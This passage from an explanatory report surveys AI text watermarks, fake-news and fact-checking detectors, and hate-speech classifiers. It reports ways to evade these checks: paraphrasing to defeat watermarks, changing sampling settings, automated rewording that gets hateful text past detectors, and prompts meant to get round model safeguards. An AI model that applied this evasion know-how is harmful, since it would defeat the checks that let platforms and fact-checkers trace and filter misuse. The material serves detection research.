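where p(v) is the model's probability for word v. Unmarked text averages 0.5. The two equally likely words give 0.625, while a choice between words with probabilities of 99% and 1% gives only 0.505. The real system runs several rounds with different scores in each, so every word carries more evidence, but a predictable word still carries hardly any.

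There is also a distorting mode, which slightly reduces quality for a stronger signal, according to a summary by Nature Asia. Google tested the non-distorting mode by serving a watermarked version of its Gemini chatbot to some users and comparing their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with those of other users, over about 20 million responses. The differences were not statistically significant. ZURB's *A Claude watermark means the model touched this, not AI wrote this* reports a 0.01% gap in thumbs-up rates. In a separate controlled study, people who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side saw no difference in quality.

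With that many responses, a noticeable drop in quality would probably have shown up, although thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are a crude measure. The trial did not test how often a checker finds the watermark after someone has edited the text.

A later evaluation, *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026), supports the result on quality. SynthID-Text affected prose no more than changing the random seed did. On computer code, it lowered one model's correctness by up to three percentage points and had no measurable effect on the other's, but detection was close to chance. Code leaves a model few choices, so there is little room for a watermark.

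### Who marks text, and who can check it

Google added its SynthID-Text watermark to Gemini in 2024 and released the software for other developers to use, as Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024) reports. The software does not include Gemini's key. OpenAI had also developed a text watermark by then but had not released it. TechRadar's *OpenAI has an AI text detector but doesn't want to release it* describes a worry that watermarking could harm people who use AI for benign purposes, including those who don't speak English. In 2026, the EU's AI Act began requiring providers to mark generated text in a machine-readable way.

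Anthropic announced its watermark, a version of SynthID-Text, in August 2026. It applies worldwide because the company had no durable way to limit it by region. At first it covered only models launched from 2 August onwards. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* now lists 19 models, including many older ones. For six of those, the watermark may be unreliable if a user changes the temperature, top-k or top-p setting, which gives an adversary an easy way to weaken it.

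OpenAI took a narrower approach. In *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, published on 5 October 2026, the company describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations. Rijo (2026) reports details of the rollout and the company's test results in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Text that carries a watermark | Output of supported Claude models, including through cloud partners | ChatGPT and Codex output for eligible users in the EU, phased in from October; other developers' use of its models only if they switch it on |
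| Where | Worldwide | EU; the option for developers is worldwide |
| Who can check a text | Eligible organisations such as regulators, police, media, fact-checkers, researchers and educational bodies, plus some businesses checking their own Claude output | Researchers and expert organisations that OpenAI approves case by case |
| Published detection rate | None in its announcement or help article | About 80% of 200-token passages at a 1% false positive target |

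The public can't check text with either company's tool, although both companies offer public checkers for other media. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes one for images and audio. Rijo reports that OpenAI restricts its text checker because it could miss watermarks or give false positives. The restriction also makes evasion harder, since a propagandist with free access could keep rewording a post until the checker found nothing. But Anthropic's examples of eligible organisations don't include social media platforms, which would have the most use for a checker.

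### How reliable the new watermarks are

OpenAI's watermarking method is called textGrain. In the company's tests, as reported by Rijo, the checker found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages (roughly 150 words) and about 95% of 400-token ones, with a target false-positive rate of 1%. Detection rates were substantially lower for mathematics, which allows less freedom in word choice. When a quarter of the words were changed, detection fell to 17%.

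In the example of a million posts, of which 2% are machine-written, suppose every machine-written post is 200 tokens long and carries OpenAI's watermark. At these rates, the checker would correctly flag 16,000 posts and wrongly flag 9,800, a precision of 62%. If the operator had changed a quarter of the words, the checker would correctly flag only 3,400 posts, and precision would fall to 26%.

Most social media posts are much shorter than 200 tokens. The evidence in a watermark grows roughly with the square root of a text's length, so a rough extrapolation from OpenAI's two figures suggests that the checker would catch only about 15% of 40-token posts. Checking an account's posts together would help, as Chakraborty and colleagues argued for origin detectors, but only if the account used the marked model for most of them.

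Newer methods do better in their developers' own tests. Watermark keys often make a model's answers to the same question more alike, because they replace random draws with repeatable ones. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca*, published on 2 December 2026, describes a method that restores some of the variety by picking one of several hidden sets of keys for each request. Mistral reports detecting 91–95% of 256-token responses at a target of 0.1% false positives, more than SynthID-Text or textGrain at a similar loss of variety. *TextSeal2* (2026), which presents a rival method, reports that textGrain had the best detection of several earlier methods for a given amount of variety, but slows the model down. Mistral's results are for unedited text, so they don't show whether its watermark would survive changes to a quarter of the words any better than OpenAI's.

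### Testing for a watermark without the key

Outsiders have trouble confirming that a watermark even exists. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) looked for one in Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is marked. He had the model write a long number and then choose one of four words, such as plums, limes, dates or kiwis. If a watermarking key was influencing the output, the digits just before the choice should have pushed it towards particular fruits in a consistent way.

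The first ten versions of the test found no watermark. Desyatirikov then used an open model that he had watermarked himself to show why this was weak evidence that none existed. SynthID-Text leaves a word unmarked if it follows a sequence that has already appeared, to avoid repeating the same choice. If the program also counts sequences in the user's request, asking the model to copy a number turns the watermark off where the test looks for it.

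A redesigned test did find an effect. The probability of Fable's preferred fruit varied by 0.57 depending on the last digit, compared with 0.07 and 0.12 for two Claude models that were then unmarked. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, and more often for some digits than others, so the result was inconclusive under the rules Desyatirikov had set in advance. The probability also varied by 0.59 in an unmarked model from another company, so the size of the effect is weak evidence by itself. Better evidence came later, when Anthropic marked the two comparison models and one of them began to vary as much as Fable.

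Outsiders must work so hard just to find out whether a watermark exists that they have little hope of measuring how often the official checker is right. *Watermarks Without Verification* treats the lack of verification as a bigger failure than any fault in watermarking itself, and calls for standard tests and independent audits.

### What a watermark shows

A watermark indicates that a particular company's model probably handled the text at some point, but not how much the model contributed. In Kirchenbauer and colleagues' test, about 80% of the words in marked text were favoured. If a person writes 100 words and the model writes another 100, the expected number of favoured words is 50 + 80 = 130, the same total as in the worked example. A text written entirely by the model, but with fewer free choices, could have the same count.

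Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports that a human text may test positive even if Claude only proofread, formatted or translated it. Anthropic says a light proofread may leave too little of the watermark to detect, since only the words Claude chose carry it. At the same 80% rate, ten corrections in a 200-word text would add about three favoured words to the expected 100, which is far too few to notice. Claude chooses every word of a translation, so even a faithful translation of a politician's speech would carry a watermark. An adversary could also have Claude reword a genuine leaked memo and then cite the watermark as evidence of forgery.

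The absence of a watermark does not prove that a person wrote the text. Someone may have paraphrased it, or it may be too short to test. Another company's model may have written it, in which case Anthropic's key cannot be used to detect it, even if that company also marks its output. Anyone can also download an open-weight model and run it without a watermark. A propagandist outside the EU has a simpler option, because under OpenAI's rollout ChatGPT produces unmarked text there by default, even when the text is meant for European readers.

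Google DeepMind (2024) wrote that its watermark, SynthID, "isn't a silver bullet" but could help people make informed decisions about what they read. OpenAI argues that no single technique is enough, and that signals of origin give journalists and platforms useful context. Brookings' *Detecting AI fingerprints* sets the realistic aim of identifying most of the output of popular models, with limited use when the stakes are high. That aim seems about right, because most people who use a chatbot have no reason to hide it, and a watermark could identify their text with fewer false accusations than a detector that judges style. A watermark could also flag text from careless propagandists, but it would not reveal who they were, because neither company's checker identifies the user.

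A watermark also does not indicate whether the text is true. A fact-checker who found one in a notice about polling hours would still have to confirm the hours with the county.

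## Experiments on telling false text from true

Researchers have often tried to detect falsehood from style, because people tend to write differently when they lie, and unreliable websites tend to use more sensational language than established newspapers. A classifier can learn these differences from labelled articles without checking any facts. This approach works less well when honest and dishonest writers use the same software to generate their text.

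### One model for true and false stories

Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) tested stylometry, the statistical analysis of writing style, in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*. They built two datasets and, unlike Grover's developers, labelled text by whether it was true.

The first experiment simulates a journalist using a model to extend an article. The researchers took CNN stories with accompanying questions about their content and had Grover add a one-sentence answer to each story. Asked "Where was the suspect stopped?", for example, Grover answered "2 blocks from the U.S. Capitol." The researchers discarded the 29% of answers that made no sense and labelled the rest by hand, counting an answer as fake if any part of it was false. The labels separate answers a responsible journalist would publish from those a propagandist would.

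For the second dataset, a program reversed statements in *New York Times* articles. It deleted "not" or "no" in some places and added the same number where GPT-2 rated them most likely, so a detector could not spot altered articles by counting negations. In one article, it removed the "not" from a reporter's statement that Betsy DeVos, then the nominee for US education secretary, did not know the difference between two ways of assessing schools.

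Schuster and colleagues then retrained the largest Grover classifier for each task, including several tests of origin for comparison.

| What the detector had to tell apart | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Human articles and GPT-2 articles | 94% |
| Human articles with and without a machine-written ending | 95% |
| Human answers and Grover's answers | 83% |
| Grover's true answers and its false ones | 71% |
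| Original articles and articles with two altered statements | 53% |
| Original articles and articles with ten altered statements | 65% |

The 95% result on origin held even when the machine-written ending was a single sentence, about 1% of the article. However, comparing it with the 71% on falsity is a little unfair, because the two figures come from different material. The closest comparison is between 83% and 71%, since both tests used short answers to the same kind of question.

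The 71% also overstates how well the detector tells false text from true. A long answer contains more statements, so it is more likely to contain a false one. If each statement had a 20% chance of being false, an answer with one statement would be fake 20% of the time and an answer with three would be fake 49% of the time. A detector can exploit this without judging whether any statement is true. In the dataset itself, a simple classifier that used only the length of the answer was right 56% of the time, compared with 51% for always choosing the more common label. On false answers of ten words or fewer, the Grover detector's accuracy fell to 62%.

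Two volunteers also judged about 100 of the answers. One had only the text, as the detector did, and got an F1 of 0.68, slightly below the detector's 0.71. The other could look things up and got 0.84. With only one person in each condition, some of that gap may reflect differences between the volunteers rather than access to sources, but it seems unlikely that either could have reached 0.84 by judging style alone.

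People also beat the detector on articles with two altered statements, although the negations were highlighted for them. They recognised 91% of the originals and 59% of the altered articles. Schuster and colleagues found that the added negation had changed the meaning in only 60% of the altered articles that people missed. Some "fake" articles were therefore not false, so the 53% makes the detector look slightly worse than it should.

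### How far the 2019 result carries

People who lie usually know they are lying, and the effort may show in their wording. A language model produces likely words whether or not its user wants the truth. It can write "Turnout was 61%" and "Turnout was 16%" in the same style, so a detector that relies on style can't be used to tell which is true. This part of the argument applies to old and new models, and if anything it applies more widely now that so many honest writers use them.

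The accuracy figures of 71% and 53% should not be expected to hold for today's models. The mathematical limit on origin detectors came from the overlap between human and machine writing, but true and false claims do not overlap in that way. For example, turnout in a particular county at a particular election cannot have been both 61% and 16%. A detector with access to every fact could separate true from false perfectly, while one with no facts could use only style. Grover's classifier had few facts and relied mostly on style. Today's models have absorbed far more information about the world and can sometimes reject a story because it contradicts that information.

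### When detectors confuse machine-written with false

Classifiers trained on style can miss false stories or, worse, be biased against machine-written text. In the experiment by Su, Cardie and Nakov described earlier, a detector failed to recognise machine-written fakes because all the machine-written articles in its training data were true. Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023) showed the opposite failure in *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*. They trained ten classifiers on true and fake stories by people and fake stories by ChatGPT, but included no true stories by a machine.

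On celebrity news, the larger RoBERTa classifier detected 99.9% of the machine-written fakes and 78% of those written by people. But when Su, Zhuo and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase true stories, it classified only 24% of the paraphrases as true, compared with 81% of human-written true stories. The other nine classifiers classified between 31% and 58% of the paraphrases as true. With the RoBERTa classifier, a news agency that drafted its reports with ChatGPT would have had about three-quarters of them flagged as fake.

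After Su, Zhuo and colleagues added paraphrased true stories to the training data, the RoBERTa classifier correctly classified 91% of such paraphrases as true. The share of human-written fakes it detected also rose, from 78% to 84%. The classifier no longer treated machine style as proof of falsehood, but it still could not check claims against outside sources.

Chen and Shu (2023), in *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected?*, seem at first to contradict this, because they found machine-written falsehoods harder to catch than human-written ones. They had ChatGPT paraphrase false political stories written by people, rewrite them in a calm and convincing style, or expand their opening sentences into new stories. Ten online workers and several language models, none of them specially trained for the task, then judged which stories were factual. The table gives the share of false stories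 that they recognised as false.

| Judge | Human original | Paraphrased | Rewritten | Expanded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten readers | 40.7% | 38.4% | 24.2% | 21.4% |
| GPT-4 | 48.6% | 41.7% | 34.8% | 22.0% |
| GPT-4, told to reason first | 62.6% | 56.0% | 53.6% | 41.6% |

The two results are compatible. The classifiers had been trained on thousands of machine-written fakes labelled "fake", so they could score well by recognising machine-written text. The readers and GPT-4 had no such labels, and a sober style made the stories more believable to them.

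Chen and Shu found exceptions, such as celebrity gossip, where GPT-4 caught only 3.8% of the human-written stories and around 5% of the machine-written versions. Their dataset contained no true stories, so the test could not distinguish readers who believed anything in calm prose from readers who could not tell true from false. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), which included both true and false machine-written news, readers correctly judged 75.1% of the false stories and 65.8% of the true ones. The 21–24% that readers scored in Chen and Shu's study therefore applies to those stories but is a poor estimate of how often people fall for machine-written falsehoods in general.

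### Changing the style and keeping the story

Wu, Guo and Hooi (2023), in *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing*, attacked style-based detectors more directly. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite fake news in the style of CNN and real news in the style of the *National Enquirer*, an American tabloid, and ran 13 detectors on the results. The largest drop in F1 was 38 points.

The more a detector had relied on style, the more its score fell. On a collection of satire, hoaxes and propaganda, each written in its own style, RoBERTa's score fell from 82.1 to 52.5, close to the 50 or so expected from guessing. On celebrity gossip, it fell only from 74.1 to 71.0.

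Their own detector, SheepDog, trains on each article together with rewritten versions in a neutral tone and a sensational one. Training minimises the sum of three penalties:

$$L=L_{\text{news}}+L_{\text{style}}+L_{\text{reasons}}$$

The news penalty is high when the detector misclassifies the original article. The style penalty is high when the detector's predictions for the rewritten versions differ from its prediction for the original. The last penalty trains the detector to predict the reasons GPT-3.5 gave for doubting the fake articles, such as a lack of credible sources.

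On the satire, hoaxes and propaganda, SheepDog scored 85.6 after restyling. It scored 53.3 without the rewritten training articles and 84.8 without the reasons, so nearly all the improvement came from the rewriting. But GPT-3.5 produced the rewritten articles for both training and testing, and restyling by another model might lower the score more. SheepDog also doesn't check sources. Instead of style, it may be relying on subjects and phrases that happen to be common in fake news, which an operator could also change.

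### What recent models can tell without looking anything up

Large general-purpose models have more information to draw on. In *Many Ways to Be Fake*, Wang, Koneru and colleagues (2026) gave 11 model configurations 6,798 machine-written fake news articles and asked them to judge whether each was real or fake without searching. They based the fakes on claims that the fact-checking site Snopes had already rated. The ranges in the table cover two ways of polishing the articles.

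| Kind of fake | GPT-4o (2024) | GPT-5.1 (2025) | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented from a topic alone | 10–12% | 64–67% | 90–92% |
| Built around a false claim | 29% | 88–89% | 95% |
| Facts with small details changed | 1–2% | 46–52% | 61–66% |
| True claim in a false context | 2% | 43–47% | 63–66% |
| Facts with invented background | 1–2% | 46–56% | 70–78% |
| Imitation of a real news article | 12–13% | 60–64% | 75–77% |

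Newer models do this much better than the previous generation, so an experiment with GPT-4o is now a poor guide to what a good model can do. But the order of difficulty hardly changed. Stories that are entirely false are the easiest to detect. The hardest are those that mix a few false details into accurate reporting, which propagandists have good reason to write.

Gemini's summaries of its reasoning suggest why. Its correct verdicts most often involved factual inconsistencies and wrong names, while its mistakes more often involved the context of a story. Fakes were easier to catch when they included fabricated quotations from authorities, probably because these gave the model something it could identify as wrong, and harder to catch when they included extra true statements.

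All of the test articles were fake, so a model that answered "fake" every time would have scored 100%. The table shows that recent models reject far more fakes, but it does not show how many true stories they also reject. This matters because many models lean towards calling claims false, as the next set of tests shows.

### How evidence-based checking works

A program that can consult sources does not have to rely on what a model learned in training. Most automated fact-checking systems follow the same basic steps, which the invented post from earlier can illustrate: "Heads up, neighbours, the county is shutting the polls at 12 to save money."

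1. **Pick out a claim.** The post makes two: that the polls close at noon, and that the reason is cost. The program chooses one worth checking and rewrites it so that it makes sense alone, as in "Polling stations in Ellery County will close at noon on election day."
2. **Retrieve sources.** It turns the claim into search queries and collects pages such as the county's election notice and local news reports. Dates matter, because last year's notice may give different hours.
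3. **Compare.** A model reads each passage and decides whether it supports the claim, contradicts it or leaves it open.
4. **Give a verdict.** The program weighs the passages and labels the claim true, false or impossible to settle on the evidence found, ideally with links so that a person can check.

An error at one step makes the later steps unreliable. For example, if the program picks out only the claim about saving money, it may never look up the hours.

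### Accuracy on recent claims

*VeriTaS* (Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues, 2026), one of the best current tests, is a benchmark that adds new claims every quarter. It collects claims that professional fact-checkers have reviewed, in 54 languages and often with images or video. For the first quarter of 2026, it tested models on 1,000 claims newer than the models' training data. The models could not use sources published after a claim appeared, which stopped them from finding the fact-checker's article.

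| Model | Accuracy without search | Accuracy with search | Error with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.4% | 90.5% | 0.275 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.2% | 89.6% | 0.183 |
| Gemma 4 (open-weight) | 77.2% | 87.2% | 0.360 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.1% | 82.9% | 0.388 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.0% | 77.1% | 0.353 |
| GPT-4o | 45.3% | 59.6% | 0.841 |

Accuracy here is the share of claims that a model correctly labelled as acceptable, unacceptable or undecided. Half of the claims were acceptable and half were unacceptable, so a program that gave every claim either one of those labels would score about 50%.

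The error column reflects confidence. Each verdict is a number from −1 (certainly unacceptable) to 1 (certainly acceptable), and the error is the average squared difference from the correct score. A completely confident wrong answer gives a squared difference of 4, while an answer of 0, meaning "not enough information", gives 1 when the correct score is −1 or 1. Claude's error of 0.183 is equivalent to getting about one verdict in 22 completely wrong and the rest exactly right. Rothermel and colleagues would consider an error of 0.1 acceptable, but no model's error was that low.

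Loki, a more elaborate system designed for fact-checking, scored 52.0% with Claude Opus 4.6, far less than the same model scored with a plain search tool.

Many models were more likely to call a true claim false than to call a false claim true. With search, Gemini 3.1 Pro's error was 0.643 on acceptable claims and 0.132 on unacceptable ones, although Claude's errors on the two were about equal. As with origin detectors, false alarms make up a larger share of flags when the target is rare. If 5% of checkable claims are false and a checker is right about 90% of the time on both true and false claims, about two-thirds of its flags are wrong.

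Fact-checkers seldom publish articles about true claims, so Rothermel and colleagues created the acceptable half of the benchmark by having language models correct false claims. Human reviewers had concerns about only around 5% of all the claims, but the corrected claims may still differ from the ordinary true statements people post on social networks.

### Fresh events

A model that cannot search does worse on recent claims. When Rothermel and colleagues tested models without search, the average error rose from roughly 0.6 on claims that predate the end of a model's training data to above 0.8 on later ones. Older benchmarks therefore overstate how well models would do on breaking news, because the training data may have included the claims and even the verdicts.

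*Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) points out that a model can settle many recently published claims using facts from its training. A post from this week about the first Moon landing is an easy case, though some claims are harder because the model has to combine several older facts. A test made up of recent posts may therefore be easier than its dates suggest.

Search can close much of the gap if somebody has published good evidence. In *CAAFC* (2026), Llama 3.3, given retrieved evidence, correctly judged 90.8% of 196 claims from after its release, nearly the same as for older claims. But in the first hour after a rumour about an explosion, a search may find only other people repeating the rumour, and the correct verdict is then "not enough information".

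Finding evidence is also harder than reading it. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) tested six models on 1,913 Japanese claims taken from language models' answers. Their results differed more when they had to find evidence themselves. When the test specified a date for judging a claim, only some models took it into account. A checker that ignores the date could accept last year's polling hours as correct.

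### True but misleading

Suppose someone posts, "Turnout fell in three Ellery County precincts", and leaves out that turnout rose from 54% to 61% across the county. If the post is accurate, a program that checks it against the official results will pass it.

Rothermel and colleagues deal with such cases by scoring a claim's truth and its context separately and using the lower score. A claim with 0.9 for truth and −0.6 for context gets −0.6 overall and counts as unacceptable. This definition is sensible, but it makes checking harder. Confirming a statement takes one good source, while detecting an omission requires working out what a reader would conclude from the statement and then looking for facts that would change that conclusion.

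Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *VEX-Bench*, give some evidence of how much misleading text a claim-by-claim check can miss. They had seven recent models turn factual articles into misleading ones, then used Claude Sonnet 4.6, with web search, to check how well the claims in each version were supported. The originals scored about 96%. The misleading versions scored between 25% and 83%, depending on how the model had been prompted, so at the upper end most of what a misleading article contains is true.

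Some models tested in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* did much worse when they had to judge a claim inside the full answer it came from.

### Polluted sources and the cost of checking

Retrieval relies on the sources being more reliable than the claim, which an operator can undermine by publishing the same lie in several places. If five invented local news sites report that the polls close at noon, a checker that counts agreeing pages will find five confirmations, all from one person. The checker must give the county's own page more weight than any number of unknown sites, and must not treat copied reports as independent. Ranking websites by reliability helps but is imprecise, because one site can host both an official notice and an anonymous comment.

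Huang and colleagues' fake articles show how hard such pages can be to judge. In the articles that models invented from scratch, the experts quoted were mostly fictitious, but the institutions were often real, including government agencies such as the US Federal Reserve. A checker that looks up one of these institutions will find that it exists. Some claims could be settled only by an expert or with unpublished data. Huang and colleagues did not plant their articles where a checker would retrieve them, so their results do not measure how often pollution would mislead a checker.

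They found that generating an article cost 1.45 US cents on average and checking it cost 17.86 cents, about 12 times as much. For individual models, the ratio ranged from 3.6 to 169. At the average price, checking a million articles would cost about $179,000, more than 100 times the price of running Pangram's origin detector on a million short posts. A platform could save money by checking only what is spreading and reusing a verdict when the same claim comes back. An operator can respond by wording each version differently, so the platform first has to recognise it as the same claim.

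### What laboratory fakes leave out

Researchers produced most of the false stories in these experiments themselves, which let them control exactly what was false but also determined what the detectors were tested on. Wang, Koneru and colleagues took their methods from an earlier study in which participants had an incentive to write convincing fake news with a model's help. They acknowledge that political operators may work differently. Their labels are based on the instructions given to the model, which do not guarantee that an article is false. In a sample of 480 articles, reviewers could not confirm 18 as either true or false.

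VeriTaS is closer to real conditions, because its false claims circulated before anyone tested a model on them. But fact-checkers chose those claims from everything online, presumably because they were prominent and could be checked. Nobody knows how well the same models would do on falsehoods that fact-checkers missed or gave up on.

All of these tests depend on the text containing something false or misleading. But Wang, Koneru and colleagues note that some of the most influential campaigns have mainly tried to disrupt trust. An account that asks every day why the county is "really" changing its voting machines may disrupt trust without making a claim that a fact-checker could look up.

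## Tests of classifiers for biased and offensive text

The earlier post about the immigrant who stole a bicycle would pass a fact-check, but an offensive-text classifier should flag it for the word "vermin".

### From a written policy to a flag

Developers usually start with a written policy, such as "no posts that degrade people for their origin". People then label thousands of example posts as allowed or forbidden. The developers train a model to reproduce those labels, and whoever runs the model chooses a score threshold for removing a post or sending it to a moderator.

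OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that a classifier built this way is not trained on the policy itself. It has to infer the rule from what the forbidden examples have in common. If most of the training posts that mention immigrants are abusive, the classifier can learn to treat the word "immigrant" as a sign of abuse. Changing the policy also requires new labels and retraining.

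Some newer systems read the policy each time they judge a text. The table compares three approaches.

| | Scoring service | Developer's moderation model | Model that reads a policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Perspective, from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw | OpenAI's moderation service | gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model from OpenAI |
| Who defines offence | Jigsaw | OpenAI, in 13 fixed categories | The operator, in writing |
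| Output | Scores from 0 to 1 for toxicity, insult, threat and so on | Scores for the categories | A verdict with the reasoning behind it |
| To change the rules | Wait for Jigsaw | Wait for OpenAI | Edit the policy |

Llama Guard, a series of models from Meta, falls between the last two columns. *ExpGuard* (2026) describes the first three versions, each a general language model that Meta retrained to classify content. The second version labels a text "safe" or "unsafe" and names the categories it violates. An operator can put different categories in the prompt, but *AdaGuard* (2026) groups Llama Guard with the older systems because Meta trained it on a predefined list. Meta released a fourth version in 2025. Alibaba's alternative, Qwen3Guard, has a middle label, "controversial", for content that some platforms would allow and others would not (*GuardReasoner-Omni*, 2026).

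Having a reasoning model read the policy every time is slow and expensive. OpenAI therefore runs small, fast classifiers first and sends only the relevant content to its reasoning model. Even so, safety reasoning has used up to 16% of the total computing power in some of its recent launches. The company says a conventional classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can be more accurate than the reasoning model.

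### Perspective and the meaning of its score

Perspective was free and easy to use, and much of the research on online abuse relies on it. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, its last day is 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw offers no help with moving to another service.

*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied the service and concluded that it was never fit for the central role it came to play. Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to drive people out of a discussion. One problem was that the people who labelled the training data could apply either half of this definition alone, so a rude comment that would drive nobody away could still count as toxic. The service also scored only the first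 501 characters of a text, a limit missing from its documentation.

Jigsaw's toxicity scores are easy to misread. Jigsaw adjusted them on a collection in which half the comments were toxic, so a score of 0.9 means roughly a 90% chance of toxicity only where half of all comments are toxic. On a forum where 2% are toxic, the same score would mean a chance of about 16%, by the base-rate reasoning that applies to origin detectors.

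Jigsaw also retrained the model without announcing every update. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored an old set of 100,000 text fragments in 2023, the labels of about 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, reducing the number of toxic fragments by 49%. Nobody will be able to repeat such a check after the shutdown, so Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues have released the scores for 5.9 million snippets as a fixed record.

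### Early tests

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) made the 100,000 fragments in *RealToxicityPrompts* by cutting sentences from the web in half. They gave the first halves to five language models, including GPT-2 and GPT-3, and had each model write 25 continuations per opening. Even when Perspective rated the opening as harmless, the chance that at least one of the 25 was toxic was between 44% and 60%, depending on the model. For GPT-3 it was 50%, or about 2.7% per continuation if each carried the same risk.

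Blocking a list of offensive words lowered GPT-2's figure only from 48% to 43%, while further training on non-toxic text lowered it to 23%. These models are long out of date, and so are the risk figures. The study still gives reason for caution about Perspective, its measuring tool, which agreed with the researchers on 88 of 100 human documents but on only 80 of 100 texts by GPT-2.

A classifier's average score does not show what kind of text it gets wrong. For *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) borrowed a method from software engineering and wrote a separate test for each thing a classifier should be able to do. They interviewed 21 staff at 16 organisations that deal with online hate, then wrote 3,728 short test sentences in 29 groups. Many of the harmless sentences differ from a hateful one by only a few words. The table shows some of Perspective's results.

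| Type of sentence | Correct label | Correctly classified |
|---|---|---|
| Direct threats against a group | Hateful | 100% |
| Calling a group scum or pests | Hateful | 98.6% |
| Implied contempt, without open insults | Hateful | 85.0% |
| Insults using a slur | Hateful | 66.0% |
| Neutral mentions, such as "I live with two immigrants" | Not hateful | 84.1% |
| Praise, such as "I love immigrants" | Not hateful | 54.0% |
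| Slurs that members of a group use about themselves | Not hateful | 28.4% |
| Objections that quote a hateful remark | Not hateful | 15.6% |
| Negated hate, such as "No immigrant deserves to die" | Not hateful | 3.8% |

Perspective recognised open hate almost perfectly, but it also labelled objections to that hate as hateful. Another commercial product, SiftNinja, classified 96.2% of the negated sentences correctly, but only because it flagged so little, and it caught no more than half of any kind of hate. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the method to ten languages.

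The third early benchmark deals with hate that contains no slurs. For *ToxiGen*, Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) used GPT-3 to write 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, half of them toxic and half harmless. Of these, 98.2% contain no slurs or swear words. The equal split was meant to keep the mention of a group from predicting toxicity. In one earlier dataset, more than 93% of the posts that mentioned Jewish people were toxic, so a classifier could do well on those posts by flagging all of them.

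Hartvigsen and colleagues labelled the text in ToxiGen according to its prompts, counting GPT-3's output as toxic if the prompt gave it toxic examples to imitate. Human annotators agreed with 94.5% of those labels in a difficult subset. Classifiers retrained on the data improved by 7–19% on three collections of subtle hate written by people, which is good evidence that what they learned from the machine-written examples applies more generally.

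### Machine-written hate

Developers trained most offensive-text classifiers on posts by people, so it was unclear how well the classifiers would work on a language model's output. In *HateBench*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) had six models write about 34 groups, sometimes using prompts meant to get round the models' safeguards. People labelled the results, which left 7,838 texts for testing eight detectors. The table gives the average F1 for hateful and harmless text.

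| Detector | Text by GPT-3.5 | Text by GPT-4 | Text by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 0.878 | 0.621 | 0.679 |
| OpenAI's moderation model | 0.905 | 0.658 | 0.632 |
| TweetHate (open-source) | 0.840 | 0.824 | 0.742 |

The detectors did better on GPT-3.5's text than on human posts, so machine authorship alone was no obstacle. Shen and colleagues concluded that detectors struggle with hate from newer models, but their figures suggest that Perspective's main problem with GPT-4 was false alarms. It correctly classified only 46.3% of GPT-4's harmless texts, compared with 81.5% of GPT-3.5's. With that many false alarms, its F1 score on GPT-4's text would have been about 0.63 even if it had caught every hateful text. Its actual score was 0.621, so it missed very little hate. Swearing may explain the false alarms, since GPT-4 swore in 53% of its harmless texts, often for emphasis, and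 GPT-3.5 in only 17%.

*HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) repeated the study with three newer generators. Two of them, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS, produced no hateful text and declined about 83% of the requests. GPT-4, which had written 321 hateful texts in the first study, now wrote none. But Mistral-Instruct, a small open-weight model, wrote 1,253, more than any other model in either study. Someone who wants to produce hateful text in bulk would choose a model that complies. The study also doesn't show how well detectors would do on hateful text from the strongest current models, because the test contains none.

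OpenAI has since replaced its moderation model. The new model had an F1 of 0.838 on the original texts. On those by GPT-4 it scored 0.658, the same as Shen and colleagues had recorded for its predecessor. It came first on the newly generated texts, but another OpenAI model, GPT-5-mini, had labelled them. GPT-5-mini agreed with human labels on 87.6% of a sample of 900 texts, and in most of its errors it labelled harmless text as hateful.

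Both studies also tested rewording. Shen and colleagues used automatic tools that change words, spellings or whole sentences until a detector no longer flags the text, and most of the hateful texts eventually got past each of three leading detectors. Becker and colleagues confirmed the general result but found that the original sample included some texts that one detector would have passed unaltered. With a fairer sample, the rewording's success rate was about six percentage points lower. They also found that some of the rewording removed the hate, in which case the detector was right to pass the text. Of ten paraphrases they checked by hand after a test against Perspective, four were no longer hateful and five no longer targeted the same group.

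### Hostility in polite language

A writer can also leave out the insults from the start. An invented post from Ellery County might read: "A town has to protect its water. Since the new families moved in on Mill Road, the wells have been running low." The first sentence states a value that nearly everyone shares, and the second makes a claim about a group. The post leaves readers to conclude that the families should go.

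Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz (2026), in *SoftHateBench*, tested 12 systems on hateful text expressed politely or indirectly. They took 4,745 hateful posts, identified the conclusion each one argued for, and had a language model write a polite argument for the same conclusion. They then made two vaguer versions, one that replaces the targeted group's name with a coded reference and another that hides the hostility behind disclaimers and hints. The table shows the share of each version that some of the systems flagged as hate.

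| System | Original hate | Polite argument | Coded group name | Hints and disclaimers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
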